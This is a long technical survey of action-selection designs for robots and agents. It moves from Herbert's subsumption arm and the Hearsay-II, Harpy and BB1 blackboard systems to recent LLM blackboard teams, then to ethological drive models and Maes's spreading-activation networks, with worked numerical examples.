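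According to Brooks, the serial links between Herbert's processors carried at most ten 24-bit messages a second, which is far too slow for sharing images or detailed maps. The modules instead did much of their coordinating through the world. When one module moved the hand or the can, another module's sensor detected the change and set off the next movement.

*A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) explains how this worked for the arm, which had 15 behaviours on eight of the processors. The hand always pointed straight down. An infrared beam ran between its two fingers, so anything between them broke the beam. The fingertips had contact switches, and a switch in the wrist detected upward force. Two more infrared beams pointed forward and crossed about 2 inches in front of the hand.

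Suppose Herbert has stopped at a table with a can on it. A retrieval then goes as follows:

1. Engarde raises the hand from its travelling position and moves it outward. When the hand reaches the near edge of the arm's working area, Engarde stops sending commands.
2. No other module has anything to respond to yet, so the default behaviour, Descend, lowers the hand until the fingertips touch the table.
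3. The contact sets off Bounce, which raises the hand, and Surface, which moves it forward and slightly down until it touches the table again. The hand hops across the table in this way.
4. One of the forward beams detects the can, and Extend moves the hand toward it.
5. When the can is at the point where the beams cross, Over moves the hand straight up. Extend continues for a short time after the beams lose sight of the can, so once the hand is just above the can it moves forward, and the can passes between the fingers.
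6. The can breaks the beam between the fingers, and Grab closes them. Stop holds the hand still in the meantime, because the fingers close slowly and the hand could otherwise move past the can.
7. The hand is now motionless and away from its parking position. This sets off Hoist, which lifts the can nearly to the top of the working area and draws it back toward the robot. Home then takes over and parks the hand.

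To put a can down, the robot lowers the hand until the can touches a surface. The surface pushes the can up against the wrist switch, and Deposit opens the fingers.

The controller doesn't store this order. The forward beams provide enough information to locate the can, but no module passes the can's location to the fingers. Extend and Over only move the hand until the can breaks the beam that triggers Grab. Grasping a can is emergent in the narrow sense, because Grab contains nothing about finding cans, and Extend and Over contain nothing about closing the fingers.

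Connell originally wrote Home to protect the arm, which sometimes got stuck or reached the limit of its movement. In both cases the arm stopped moving, so Home pulled it back whenever it stopped. Later, Stop began to halt the hand to give the fingers time to close, and this also triggered Home. Connell therefore needed no new module to bring back a can.

### When one signal has several causes

The same simplicity makes the controller easy to trigger by mistake. Home responds whenever Herbert's hand is motionless, whatever made it stop. Grab closes the fingers on anything that breaks the beam, including a person's hand. Connell planned for that case: a person who tries to shake free presses the wrist switch, and Deposit opens the fingers. Stop responds to any change in the finger beam, so the arm also pulls back after letting go of something, which means a retracted arm doesn't prove that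 Herbert has a can.

Gat quotes a general version of this objection from Hartley, who had built a subsumption controller and found that communicating through the world was useful in only a few cases. Very similar states of the world could call for different responses depending on what had happened before, and a module that responds only to the present state can't distinguish such cases. Even Extend needed a short memory of its last sighting to get the hand over the can.

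### How well Herbert worked

Connell calls Herbert a "working" robot and stresses that nobody had altered the office for it. In his thesis, he also set out to examine the limits of this kind of control, in which each module uses only local information, stores no state and computes independently of the others. Gat is much harsher, calling Herbert "very unreliable" and saying there is no record of it completing a retrieval without a flaw. But Gat, who worked on rival designs, also wrote that no later subsumption robot had matched what Herbert could do.

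Connell and Gat may both be right, because a robot whose abilities all work fairly well can still seldom complete a long task. If each step of a ten-step retrieval succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole retrieval succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. With twenty steps, the figure drops to 12 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a robot with a planner, but Shakey's PLANEX checked after each step which part of the plan still applied. Herbert's arm controller does not compare the result of a movement with the intended result.

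Herbert could often try again, however. If its hand missed the can on one hop, it might find it on the next, so a flawed run could still end with a can delivered. Gat's remark therefore doesn't mean that Herbert never brought a can home. But it leaves the claim of emergence weaker for the full retrieval than for the grasp, because emergence in the narrow sense requires the robot to complete the task.

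### Modules, surroundings and designer

It is hard to tell how much of these robots' orderly behavior came from their modules, their bodies or their surroundings, because each module was made for a particular body in a particular kind of place. Changing one of these gives some idea of how much it contributed. Genghis walked with a different gait on the same floor when it had a different walk machine, so the gait came from that module and from Brooks, who wrote it. Taylor's simulation used the same learning method with a four-legged body, and the robot kept falling, so at least some of Genghis's success in learning to walk must have come from its body.

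Herbert used its surroundings where a planner would have used stored data. The table guided the hand at the right height, and a beam blocked by the can showed that the can was ready to be grasped. Connell therefore didn't have to keep a model of the table up to date.

Even so, Connell himself seems to have supplied the largest share of the order in Herbert's arm. Under the fixed priorities, the hand would have got stuck open or closed, so he gave Excess, the module that limits the force of the grip, a rule for when to give up control. Another module, Edge, stops the hand before the arm is fully extended, because Hoist requires the arm to rise straight up, which it could not do from further out. Connell called the modules that search the table an "operational representation of the fact that objects often rest on surfaces". Shakey's builders would have written that fact as a logical statement,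 while Connell built it into the way the hand moves, but in both cases a person had to know it first. Hoist similarly depends on the space above the can being empty. If the can stood under a low shelf, the same chain of triggers would probably drive the hand up into it.

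## Blackboard systems: specialists sharing one memory

The modules of a blackboard system coordinate through a shared memory, called the blackboard, rather than through the world as Herbert's did. Each module is a specialist that reads the blackboard and adds to it when it can contribute. People usually compare this to experts standing around a real blackboard, each stepping forward when the work reaches something they know about.

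Researchers at Carnegie-Mellon University built the first blackboard system, Hearsay-II, between 1973 and 1976. It was a program with no robot body, designed to understand spoken questions about a collection of computer science abstracts. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded it and several other speech systems in the same five-year programme.

Speech suited the design because every stage of understanding it involves guesswork. If a program hears "till Bob rings" but can't distinguish "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings", it has four candidate phrases and can't choose between them by sound alone. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues (1980), in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, call each guess a hypothesis. On the blackboard, a hypothesis has a label (such as the word "Feldman"), a start and end time within the recording, and a credibility rating from 0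 to 100. The blackboard has several levels, including segments of sound, syllables, words, word sequences and phrases.

The specialists are called knowledge sources, and Hearsay-II had about a dozen. Each consists of a condition and an action. For example, the word-finding source's condition is that a new syllable hypothesis has appeared, and its action is to post words that contain the syllable. No knowledge source calls another or needs information about the others.

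Many conditions can hold at once, and running every action would overwhelm the computer. A scheduler therefore keeps a list of the waiting actions, gives each a priority, and runs the one with the highest priority. That action changes the blackboard, which satisfies new conditions, and the cycle repeats. The priority depends on the hypotheses that triggered the action, a short description of what the action is likely to add, and how good the existing hypotheses are for that stretch of speech. Erman and colleagues call this approach "opportunistic" because the program works wherever its evidence is currently best.

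### From sound to sentence

Erman and colleagues trace the program's work on the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. The first knowledge source cut the signal into short segments and estimated how well each matched 98 speech sounds. The second grouped the segments into rough syllable types, such as a stop consonant followed by an i-like vowel for "by". The third looked up the words that contain each syllable type, compared their pronunciations with the segments, and posted the best candidates, 90 words in all, on the blackboard. Four of these were right, but "any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.

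Ratings of single words were unreliable, so another source looked for grammatical word sequences whose timing fitted together. It posted four starting points: "are" at the beginning of the sentence (97), "and Feldman" at the end (90), "eight" (85) and "Shaw and Marvin" (75). The program then tried to extend the better ones. A source named Predict listed the words that the grammar allowed next to a phrase, and Verify compared them with the sound. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and Verify rejected 277 of them.

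| Place in the sentence | Right word | Some rivals |
|---|---|---|
| After "are" | any (65) | Reddy (85), Hugh (55), you (55) |
| Before "and Feldman" | Feigenbaum (80) | Weizenbaum (70), Ullman (70), Norman (70) |
| Before "Feigenbaum and Feldman" | by (80) | about (75), not (75), cite (70) |
| Before "by Feigenbaum and Feldman" | any (65) | these (25), written (25) |

At the first of these places, the program scored the wrong phrase highest, giving "are Reddy" 91 and "are any" 86. Neither new word had a very high rating, so the scheduler tried other starting points that were nearly as good and found "Feigenbaum" in front of "and Feldman". "Feigenbaum" was rated 80, lower than the 85 for "Reddy", but it was much longer, and the scheduler favoured longer hypotheses. It now worked mainly on this end of the sentence.

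"By Feigenbaum and Feldman" scored 84, and the versions with "about", "not" and "cite" in place of "by" each scored 83. The preceding word separated them. The grammar allowed only "what" before "about Feigenbaum and Feldman", and "what" matched the sound so badly that it scored 10. "Any" scored 65 before "by". When the program added it, the knowledge source that joins phrases found that "any" was also the last word of "are any", and it merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a rating of 85.

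The program then dropped several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to beat this sentence and spent about ten more steps on the rest. One of those remaining was "are Reddy cited by" (80), whose only possible next word scored 30. When the program found nothing better, it accepted the full sentence, and a last source converted it into a database query.

Verify never lowered its rating of "Reddy". The program chose the right reading because "any" fitted phrases it had built separately from both ends of the sentence. It merged phrases this way in about half the runs with this grammar, and about 80 percent of these mergers were correct.

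### Hearsay-II and Harpy

The first complete version of Hearsay-II, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a 250-word vocabulary. By September the group had built a substantially different set of knowledge sources on the same framework. A slightly improved version of that system, with a 1,011-word vocabulary, misunderstood 9 percent of its test sentences, meaning it produced the wrong query. DARPA's target was less than 10 percent. The system got at least one word wrong in 19 percent of the sentences, often without affecting the query. The test had only 23 sentences, all from one speaker, so 9 percent means two sentences.

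Another Carnegie-Mellon system, Harpy, did better in the same programme without using specialists during recognition. Its builders compiled the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how neighbouring words run together into a single network of 15,000 nodes, which took 13 hours of computing. Every path from the network's start to its end is one permitted sentence, spelled out as a series of sounds. To recognise speech, Harpy moved through the recording from left to right and kept a set of partial paths. After each segment it discarded any path whose score had fallen too far behind the best one, so it kept more paths when the evidence was unclear. It typically matched only about 3 percent of the nodes.

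Harpy misunderstood 5 percent of its test sentences and used 28 million computer instructions per second of speech. In the official tests of September 1976, Hearsay-II used 85 million and misunderstood 9 percent, or 26 percent with a second, less restrictive grammar. Harpy was tested on more sentences and more speakers. The difference in accuracy on the shared grammar could be luck, because Hearsay-II's 9 percent again comes from two mistakes, but the threefold difference in computing is more convincing.

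Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, accepted that Harpy was faster and more accurate. They thought its speed was one reason for its accuracy, because Harpy could keep a path with several badly matched sounds, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard hypotheses earlier and sometimes threw away the right one. They also pointed to Harpy's better rules for the joins between words and its longer debugging, neither of which has to do with the architecture. Hearsay-II also used something like Harpy's method on a small scale, since its procedure for rating each word used a small compiled network of the word's pronunciations.

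Hearsay-II and Harpy show that separate specialists consulting a shared memory at every step are mostly overhead once engineers know how to do a task and can write all the knowledge in one form. But Harpy's network was harder to change because each new kind of knowledge had to fit its format, and it grew very large as the permitted language became more complex. The Hearsay-II group could add or remove specialists relatively easily. They tried about 40 in three years, which would have been very slow if each change had required a 13-hour compilation.

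### What the scheduler decides

No knowledge source in Hearsay-II controls the others, but all of them wait for the scheduler, which is clearly a central selector. It is not a planner, because it looks only one action ahead and never holds a sequence of steps for recognising the sentence. It estimates what each waiting action will probably add to the blackboard, compares the estimates, and starts again after the chosen action has run. It also contains no built-in facts about particular knowledge sources. The control module in HWIM, a rival system from the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, called its specialists by name and relied on information about how they behaved.

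The designers still did some of the planning in advance. After watching training runs, they set the priorities of the phrase-building sources by hand so that the program would collect enough good starting points before it tried to extend any. They also wrote "policy" knowledge sources, which guided the search instead of posting guesses about the speech. One of these controlled how many words the word-finding source posted for each stretch of the recording, and raised the number if the search stalled. A trivial change to this policy source made the program work strictly from left to right.

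The scheduler's choices affected both accuracy and speed. In one experiment, the group compared the program with a version that ran every triggered action in each round, in no particular order. The scheduler reduced the share of sentences with an error from 48 percent to 29 percent and cut the running time by more than half. In another experiment, starting from the most credible word sequences anywhere in the sentence gave errors in 33 percent of sentences, compared with 53 percent when the program started from single words at the beginning. Researchers on two of the rival systems found instead that some kinds of left-to-right search worked better. Erman and colleagues attributed this to the starting points, because the rivals had started from single words, which had also done badly in Hearsay-II.

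Opportunism did harm at the lower levels. Earlier versions had passed promising sounds and syllables upward as soon as they appeared, but the ratings at those levels were too inaccurate to guide the search. Even at the word level, the right word ranked on average between fourth and fifth out of about 20. The September version therefore ran in a fixed order for nearly half of the route from sound to sentence, finishing all the segments before starting on syllables, and all the syllables before words.

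### Control decisions on a second blackboard

In 1985, Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford University developed an idea suggested by the policy sources, that specialists could also handle strategy. Her design became a general-purpose system called BB1, which has two blackboards. Ordinary knowledge sources work on the problem on one, and control knowledge sources use the other to post decisions about what kinds of action the system should favour. The scheduler rates each waiting action against the decisions in force and runs the highest-rated one. Control actions wait on the same list as the rest, so the system also schedules its own changes of strategy.

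*Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (Johnson and Hayes-Roth, 1987) shows this in PROTEAN, a program that works out the three-dimensional shape of a protein from biochemical constraints. PROTEAN places pieces such as helices one at a time. "Anchoring" a helix fixes it relative to a reference piece, and "yoking" two helices positions them relative to each other.

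In cycle 27 of one run, two decisions from the overall strategy were in force, one favouring anchoring and the other yoking. The highest-rated action (196), yoking helices 2 and 3, could not run because helix 3 had no anchor yet. The scheduler therefore chose the highest-rated action that could run, anchoring helix 2 (92). This left far too many possible positions for helix 2, which triggered a control source designed for such cases. The blocked yoking action triggered another. Over the next two cycles, these sources posted decisions to reduce the possible positions of helix 2 and to favour any action that would give helix 3 an anchor.

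The scheduler now rated the waiting actions against all the active decisions together and chose to anchor helix 3. Once helix 3 was anchored, a control source withdrew the decision to anchor it. The program then narrowed the possible positions of helix 2, withdrew the other new decision, and yoked the two helices in cycle 34.

The control sources settle conflicts through ratings, without exchanging reasons. The design still improves on a scheduler whose strategy is hidden in hand-set numbers, because anyone can read on the control blackboard which preferences led to an action. Control remains centralised, since the scheduler picks a single winner in each cycle. The regress of deciding how to decide ends in a standing preference for control actions, which PROTEAN posts at the start.

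By this stage the planning is also explicit. PROTEAN's strategy has ordered parts, such as defining an arrangement and then positioning pieces within it, and Johnson and Hayes-Roth call the contents of the control blackboard a plan. Several modules write and revise this plan while the work is going on, unlike a plan made by STRIPS, Shakey's planning program. Johnson and Hayes-Roth support the design with worked runs like this one. They do not compare PROTEAN with a version that has a simpler scheduler, and they leave the overhead of the extra reasoning to another report, which they say found it justified.

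### Blackboards and subsumption compared

Unlike Allen's modules, the specialists in a blackboard system share a memory. A hypothesis stays on the blackboard until one of them changes or rejects it, and any of them can use it, including one that the designers add a year later. Hypotheses on the blackboard may contradict each other, unlike the facts in a Shakey-style world model. Hearsay-II's blackboard held both "Reddy" and "any" for the same moment of speech, and this did no harm.

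The designs also handle time differently. Hearsay-II had time to deliberate because a recording doesn't change while a program works on it. One scheduler controlled everything it did, and in later attempts to run blackboard systems on parallel processors, specialists had to wait for both the shared data and the scheduler. Allen's Collide module could stop the wheels without waiting for either.

Allen's wiring settled conflicts between modules at once, but a blackboard can hold conflicting interpretations from different specialists for as long as the evidence is unclear. This let Hearsay-II recover from its early preference for "Reddy". A robot can likewise keep several interpretations of what it is looking at, but it can't carry out two conflicting movements at once. It needs a way to choose between them, which the blackboard alone doesn't provide.

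*ARIADNE* (2026) notes in a short review that robot builders generally used blackboards to connect perception, planning and execution modules around a shared model of the world. One example is the Navlab, a van that Carnegie Mellon researchers programmed to drive itself along paths and roads in the 1980s. Separate modules found the road in camera images, detected obstacles with a laser scanner, chose a path and steered. They exchanged results through a central database named CODGER, which recorded where things were. The builders kept the shared memory but dropped the scheduler. Each module ran continuously as its own program, and when it needed information that wasn't there yet, it queried the database and paused until the information arrived. The builders called this design a "whiteboard" to distinguish it from a blackboard.

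### Blackboards made of language models

In 2025 and 2026 several groups revived the blackboard to organise teams of language models. The specialists are now copies of general-purpose models with different instructions or data, and they read and write ordinary text.

*LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to questions whose answers lie in a large, untidy collection of files. A main agent posts a request for the data it needs without addressing it to anyone. Each helper agent has studied one group of files in advance and decides for itself whether it can help. In one case, three of eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file the question required.

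This system borrows the idea of knowledge sources that volunteer, but leaves out the shared partial solutions. The helpers write their replies to a separate board that only the main agent can read, so that they don't influence one another. The main agent also breaks the problem into parts, plans the work and writes the final program, which makes it a central planner.

The most informative baseline had the same main agent and helpers as the blackboard version, but the main agent assigned tasks to helpers by name. Other baselines put all the files into one prompt or used a search tool to pick five files. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the blackboard version averaged 28.5 percent correct over three benchmarks, compared with 24.0 for assignment by name, 18.5 for the search tool and 7.7 for the single prompt. The blackboard version also had the best average with each of the three other models.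 Its largest relative gain was 57 percent, a rise from 5.0 to 7.9 percent correct with the weakest model.

Salemi and colleagues attribute the gain to helpers volunteering for tasks, but some of it may come from more models looking at more files. The blackboard version sent every request to every helper and cost about 1.8 times as much per question as assigning tasks to helpers by name. A version that assigned each task to all the helpers would have separated the two explanations.

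*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025) describes a system closer to Hearsay-II. All its agents can read the public part of the blackboard, which replaces their individual memories. In each round, a control unit, also a language model, reads the blackboard and selects which agents act next. Some agents are experts that the system creates for the question. Others have fixed roles. One plans, one criticises, one deletes useless messages, and one looks for contradictions and sends the agents responsible to discuss them in a private area. Hearsay-II had no equivalent of this last agent, since it chose between rival hypotheses only by their ratings.

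On six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, the blackboard system averaged 81.7 percent, slightly more than the 80.1 percent averaged by a single Qwen model reasoning step by step. The best of the other multi-agent systems tested on all six, in which agents debate in a fixed arrangement, averaged 80.6 percent. On one set of hard mathematics problems, the single Qwen model scored 76.4 percent and the blackboard system 72.8. The blackboard system had drawn its agents at random from Qwen and Llama, a model that was worse at mathematics. With Qwen alone, it scored 78.6 percent on those problems.

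*ARIADNE* combines a blackboard with Monte Carlo tree search to write programs for coding competitions. The search tries out many possible series of steps and puts more effort into those that have scored well. *ARIADNE* describes the blackboard as a place where intermediate hypotheses, constraints and partial results accumulate for all the agents to build on, which is much the same role it had in Hearsay-II.

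Han and Zhang also in effect repeated the old experiment of removing the scheduler when they took out the control unit and let each agent decide whether to respond. Accuracy changed by half a percentage point or less, in either direction, on the three benchmarks they tried. But the system used about three to four and a half times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. In Hearsay-II, running everything had lowered accuracy as well as taking more time. Here the extra messages apparently did little harm to accuracy, so the main effect of central selection was to save money.

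## Drives and spreading activation: needs that compete for control

Hearsay-II's scheduler compared waiting actions by how much each would probably add to a solution. A drive model instead compares the agent's needs, and the strongest one controls what the agent does.

Tyrrell built a drive model for a simulated animal, starting with a deliberately naive version in which the drive to get water depended only on how short of water the animal was, regardless of whether it could see any. The table lists six of the formulas, with an invented example of a healthy animal on a quiet afternoon.

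| Activity | Drive strength | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Get water | 0.95 × water deficit, plus 0.1 in poor health, up to 0.95 | Deficit 0.7: 0.67 |
| Escape a predator | 0.99 if it is close and clearly perceived, less if not | None seen: 0 |
| Avoid a hazard | 0.98 if it is adjacent and clearly perceived, less if not | None seen: 0 |
| Reproduce | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sleep in the den | 0.95 × closeness of night | Closeness 0.2: 0.19 |
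| Scan for predators | 0.90 × time since the last look, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Time 0.5: 0.45 |

The highest number is 0.80, so the animal tries to reproduce. That number never changes, so thirst cannot win until the water deficit passes 0.84, or 0.74 if the animal is in poor health. Thirst can never outweigh a nearby predator, because its maximum is 0.95 and the drive to escape is 0.99. The model ranks emergencies in a fixed order, much like a subsumption controller, but a less urgent need such as thirst can grow until it wins. Tyrrell set the numbers by hand and improved them by trial and error.

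Tyrrell wrote a separate list of rules for each activity to turn the winning drive into a movement. An animal that needs water drinks if there is water in its own square. Otherwise it heads for water it can see or remember, and if it knows of none, it explores.

### Need and opportunity

A better model would also include what the animal can see, since a slightly hungry animal standing next to food has good reason to eat before walking off to drink. The psychologist Clark Hull, whom Tyrrell names as the main source of the drive idea, multiplied the strength of the stimulus by the strength of a learned habit. Hunger and the sight of food must still be combined into one number, and the two obvious methods, adding and multiplying, both give wrong results.

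Suppose a model calculates an animal's feeding drive from its hunger and the sight of food, each ranging from 0 to 1. If the model adds them, an animal that has just eaten (hunger 0) and can see plenty of food (0.8) has a feeding drive of 0.8. If its thirst is 0.5 and no water is in sight, its drinking drive is only 0.5, so it keeps eating. If the model multiplies them instead, a starving animal (hunger 0.9) with no food in sight has a feeding drive of 0. Even a faint urge to groom would then be stronger, so the animal would groom instead of searching for food.

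A mixed formula, hunger × (1 + sight of food), avoids both mistakes. It gives 0 for the sated animal, 0.9 for the starving one, and 1.62 for an equally hungry animal that can see the food. But the formula has to fit the kind of need. Escaping from a lion involves no internal need to multiply, so this formula would give a drive of 0.

The formula for combining a need with what the animal perceives may also have to differ between actions that serve the same need. Ethologists call eating a consummatory action, because it satisfies the need directly, and searching for food an appetitive action, because it is useful only if eating follows. Eating requires both hunger and food, so multiplying the two suits it well. Searching makes most sense when the animal is hungry and no food is in view. A single feeding drive can't represent both relationships, whichever formula produces it.

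### Lorenz's reservoir

Konrad Lorenz's hydraulic model, from 1950, adds the two kinds of stimulus. Water runs from a tap into a reservoir and presses on a valve at the bottom. An external stimulus, such as the sight of a rival, acts like a weight on a scale pan that helps to pull the valve open. In Tyrrell's notation, the force on the valve is

force = *Sp* + *kR* − *S*

where *Sp* is the strength of the external stimulus, *kR* is the pressure of the water in the reservoir, and *S* is an opposing force from higher centres in the brain. When the valve opens, the animal performs the behaviour and the water drains away. A stronger flow means a more intense performance, such as a more daring attack.

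Lorenz's model differs from a simple comparison of drives mainly in how it treats time. In most drive models, a constant internal stimulus produces a constant drive. In Lorenz's, it keeps the tap running, so the pressure rises until the animal acts. Suppose *S* is 1 and the pressure rises by 0.1 an hour. After four hours, an external stimulus must exceed 0.6 to set off the behaviour, and after eight hours it need only exceed 0.2. After ten hours, the valve is about to open without any external stimulus.

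Lorenz's model predicts that an animal deprived of the chance to perform a behaviour for long enough will perform it without a target. Ethologists call this vacuum activity, and Tyrrell notes evidence for it in many animals. Cats that have had nothing to stalk for a long time will stalk when nothing is there, and fighting fish without rivals eventually display at unsuitable objects or at empty water. A model that multiplied need by opportunity could not produce vacuum activity, because the product would be zero when there was no opportunity.

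The prediction fits some needs better than others. If escape also had a reservoir, a zebra that hadn't met a lion for weeks would eventually flee with no predator nearby. In 1959 the ethologist Robert Hinde argued more generally that the assumption of a stored fluid or energy was unrealistic and wasn't needed to explain the observations.

In a 1981 revision of Lorenz's model, external stimuli flow into the reservoir instead of pulling on the valve, which implies that a rival would leave a fish readier to fight even after swimming away. In both versions, Lorenz explained how the pressure behind one kind of behaviour builds up, but not how the animal chooses between several.

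### Tinbergen's hierarchy

Niko Tinbergen, writing at about the same time, did try to cover the whole choice, using a hierarchy of centres. General centres such as reproduction are at the top, and consummatory actions such as mating are at the bottom. Internal causes such as hormones activate a top centre, and the activation flows down toward particular actions through gates that Tinbergen called innate releasing mechanisms. Each gate opens only when the right external stimulus is strong enough. Centres on the same level also suppress each other, so usually only one of them stays active.

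For a male stickleback in breeding condition, the stimulus for fighting might be another male entering his territory. The intruder opens the gate, and activation flows from reproduction to fighting and then to particular movements. Without an intruder, the gate stays shut and activation remains at the higher level, where it drives appetitive behaviour.

This arrangement explains why searching and eating are separate. A hungry animal with no food in sight searches because hunger has activated the feeding centre but the gate to eating is closed. A sated animal ignores food because the gate is open but there is no activation behind it. The hierarchy and Lorenz's reservoir make different predictions about a deprived animal. As Tyrrell describes the hierarchy, activation cannot pass a closed gate however strong it becomes, so the animal should search harder but not perform the final act when no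 food is present. Vacuum activity, in which an animal performs such an act without its usual object, supports Lorenz's model on this point.

Tinbergen called the scheme a working hypothesis, and it doesn't specify how strongly neighbouring centres suppress each other or how activation divides between the branches below a centre. Tyrrell therefore tested a more general kind of hierarchy instead. Gerard Baerends drew up detailed hierarchies for the digger wasp and the herring gull, but he also didn't specify how a higher centre selects among the centres below it.

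### Maes's network of modules

By the late 1980s, Pattie Maes of MIT, who worked with Brooks on Genghis's learning, had a way to produce orderly sequences of actions without a hierarchy. In *How to Do the Right Thing*, Maes (1989) aimed to combine the speed of reactive robots with some of the foresight of planners. In a later summary, *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes (1991) argued that planners react too slowly and are guided only by their goals, while reactive systems have no goals and cannot anticipate the effects of their actions.

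The designer describes each module with three lists, as in STRIPS: its conditions, an "add list" of what it should make true, and a "delete list" of what it should make false. A module is executable when all its conditions hold. Maes's example is a module for picking up a board. Its conditions are that the board is within reach and the hand is empty. Its add list says that the board is in the hand, and its delete list contains both conditions.

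Each module also has an activation level, a number that changes in every round of the algorithm. It changes in six ways:

- Each condition that is true at the moment adds activation to the modules that require it. If the robot detects a board within reach, pick-up-board gains.
- Each goal adds activation to the modules that would achieve it, in proportion to the goal's strength.
- Each goal that the agent has already achieved and should preserve takes activation away from modules that would undo it. Once the robot has sanded the board, this goal becomes a "protected" one.
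- An executable module adds activation to its successors, the modules whose missing conditions it would make true. Pick-up-board activates sand-board.
- A module that is not executable adds activation to its predecessors, the modules that could supply its missing conditions. Sand-board activates pick-up-board while the hand is empty.
- Every module takes activation away from its conflicters, the modules that would undo one of its true conditions. While the robot holds the board, sand-board inhibits put-down-board.

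For module *j*, with activation *a*ⱼ, the rule is

new *a*ⱼ = *r* × [*a*ⱼ + φ*S*ⱼ + γ*G*ⱼ − δ*P*ⱼ + *B*ⱼ + (φ/γ)*F*ⱼ − (δ/γ)*C*ⱼ]

*S*ⱼ, *G*ⱼ and *P*ⱼ are the inputs from the situation, the goals and the protected goals. *B*ⱼ is the activation that *j*'s successors spread backward to it, *F*ⱼ is what its predecessors spread forward to it, and *C*ⱼ is what modules that have *j* as a conflicter take from it. The Greek letters are weights that the designer sets for the whole network. The factor *r* is the same for all modules and scales their activations so that the average equals another fixed number, π.

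The algorithm also divides each input by the number of modules that share the condition or goal, and then by the length of the receiving module's list, so a module can't gain an advantage just by having a long list. For example, if two modules require an empty hand and one of them has two conditions, that module gets φ/4 when the hand is empty.

After each round, the algorithm checks for executable modules whose activation is above a threshold, θ. If there are any, it runs the one with the highest activation and resets that module's activation to zero. If there are none, it lowers the threshold by 10 percent and does another round.

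### Two rounds of sanding and painting

Maes's example is a robot with two goals, sanding a board with strength 40 and spray-painting itself with strength 90. The network below is a much smaller version with invented settings. The robot has one hand and four modules:

- Pick-up-board requires a board within reach and an empty hand.
- Sand-board requires the board in the hand.
- Fetch-sprayer requires only an empty hand.
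- Paint-self requires the sprayer in the hand.

At the start, the hand is empty and the board is within reach. The settings are φ = 40, γ = 100, π = 25 and θ = 20. The goal strengths are taken as 0.4 and 0.9, which are multiplied by γ, so the goals add 40 and 90 units of activation. To keep the arithmetic short, δ is 0, which switches off inhibition.

Pick-up-board gets 20 units because the board is within reach and 10 because the hand is empty. Fetch-sprayer gets 20 because the hand is empty. These inputs are the same in both rounds. The last number of each sum in the third column is what the module receives from its neighbour.

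| Module | Input per round | After round 1 | Round 2 before scaling | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-up-board | 30 | 16.7 | 16.7 + 30 + 22.2 = 68.9 | 19.0 |
| Sand-board | 40 | 22.2 | 22.2 + 40 + 6.7 = 68.9 | 19.0 |
| Fetch-sprayer | 20 | 11.1 | 11.1 + 20 + 50.0 = 81.1 | 22.3 |
| Paint-self | 90 | 50.0 | 50.0 + 90 + 4.4 = 144.4 | 39.8 |

All four modules start at zero, so in round 1 they have only their inputs, which total 180. The average has to be 25, so the algorithm multiplies every number by 100/180 to bring the total to 100. Paint-self is far ahead, but it can't run without the sprayer. Of the two executable modules, pick-up-board leads with 16.7, because the situation matches more of what it needs. That is below the threshold of 20, so nothing runs and the threshold drops to 18.

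In round 2, the modules that cannot run spread their activation backward. Sand-board passes its activation of 22.2 to pick-up-board, and paint-self passes its 50 to fetch-sprayer. The executable modules also spread activation forward, at the lower weight of φ/γ = 0.4. After scaling, both executable modules are above 18, and fetch-sprayer now has more activation than pick-up-board, so the robot fetches the sprayer.

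Paint-self is now executable. In the next round it gets 40 units from the situation as well as its 90 from the goal, its activation rises to 59 after scaling, and the robot paints itself. The robot is then stuck holding the sprayer, because none of the four modules can empty its hand. If the designer adds a put-down-sprayer module, pick-up-board will spread activation back to it, and the robot can put the sprayer down, pick up the board and sand it. It would then have carried out five actions in a workable order without storing that order anywhere.

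### What the parameters trade

With a threshold θ of 15, pick-up-board would have run after round 1, before the stronger goal could affect the choice. Raising θ makes selection slower but more thoughtful, because each extra round lets activation travel one link further, so a module can gain activation from a goal several actions away.

The ratio of φ to γ sets how strongly the robot responds to what is in front of it relative to its goals. If φ rises from 40 to 200, pick-up-board leads 39.5 to 26.3 after round 1 and 31.0 to 23.2 after round 2, and further rounds do not change the order. The robot picks up the board because it is there, even though painting is the stronger goal. Maes recommends settings like this for surroundings that change quickly.

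Raising π makes the network slower to change its behavior. With π at 25, the four modules carry 100 units of old activation into each round, and 180 new units arrive. With π at 250 they would carry 1,000, so a new goal would take much longer to have an effect. Maes suggests a bias toward the past when an agent's sensors are unreliable, because a single false reading will then have little effect.

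The last parameter, δ, controls inhibition. Picking up the board and fetching the sprayer both use up the empty hand, so the two modules are conflicters. With δ above zero, each would weaken the other. The stronger of two otherwise similar modules takes away more activation than it loses, which tends to widen its lead. If δ is larger than γ, avoiding conflicts between goals counts for more than achieving the goals.

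Maes set the parameters by trial and error, which she found very difficult in some cases. Settings that worked could also fail when the task or the surroundings changed. In *Adaptive Action Selection* she therefore put a second network of the same kind above the first. Its modules monitor the first network's performance and change that network's parameters. The second network's goals are performance levels that the designer has chosen.

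Some problems may have no good parameter setting. In *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* (1995), Rhodes extended Maes's network to longer tasks and found that it performed badly when an action failed to do what its add list predicted. With a lot of inertia, the agent often repeated the failed action forever, and with less it often wavered between two solutions. Rhodes attributed both faults to the network's lack of any record of which modules have run and whether they succeeded. This seldom matters in short tasks, because resetting a module's activation to zero after it runs usually lets another module run next. When an action is five or ten steps from its goal, the failed module has time to build up its activation again.

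### Planning without a planner

Maes writes that her networks do not show "jump-first think-never" behaviour, and she credits them with a form of planning. When a chain of modules leads from the present situation to a goal, the situation feeds activation to the first modules and the goal feeds it to the last, so the whole chain becomes more active than modules that don't lead to a goal. If an action in the chain would undo something the agent needs, inhibition weakens it. In this sense, an action's consequences can affect the choice before the agent acts.

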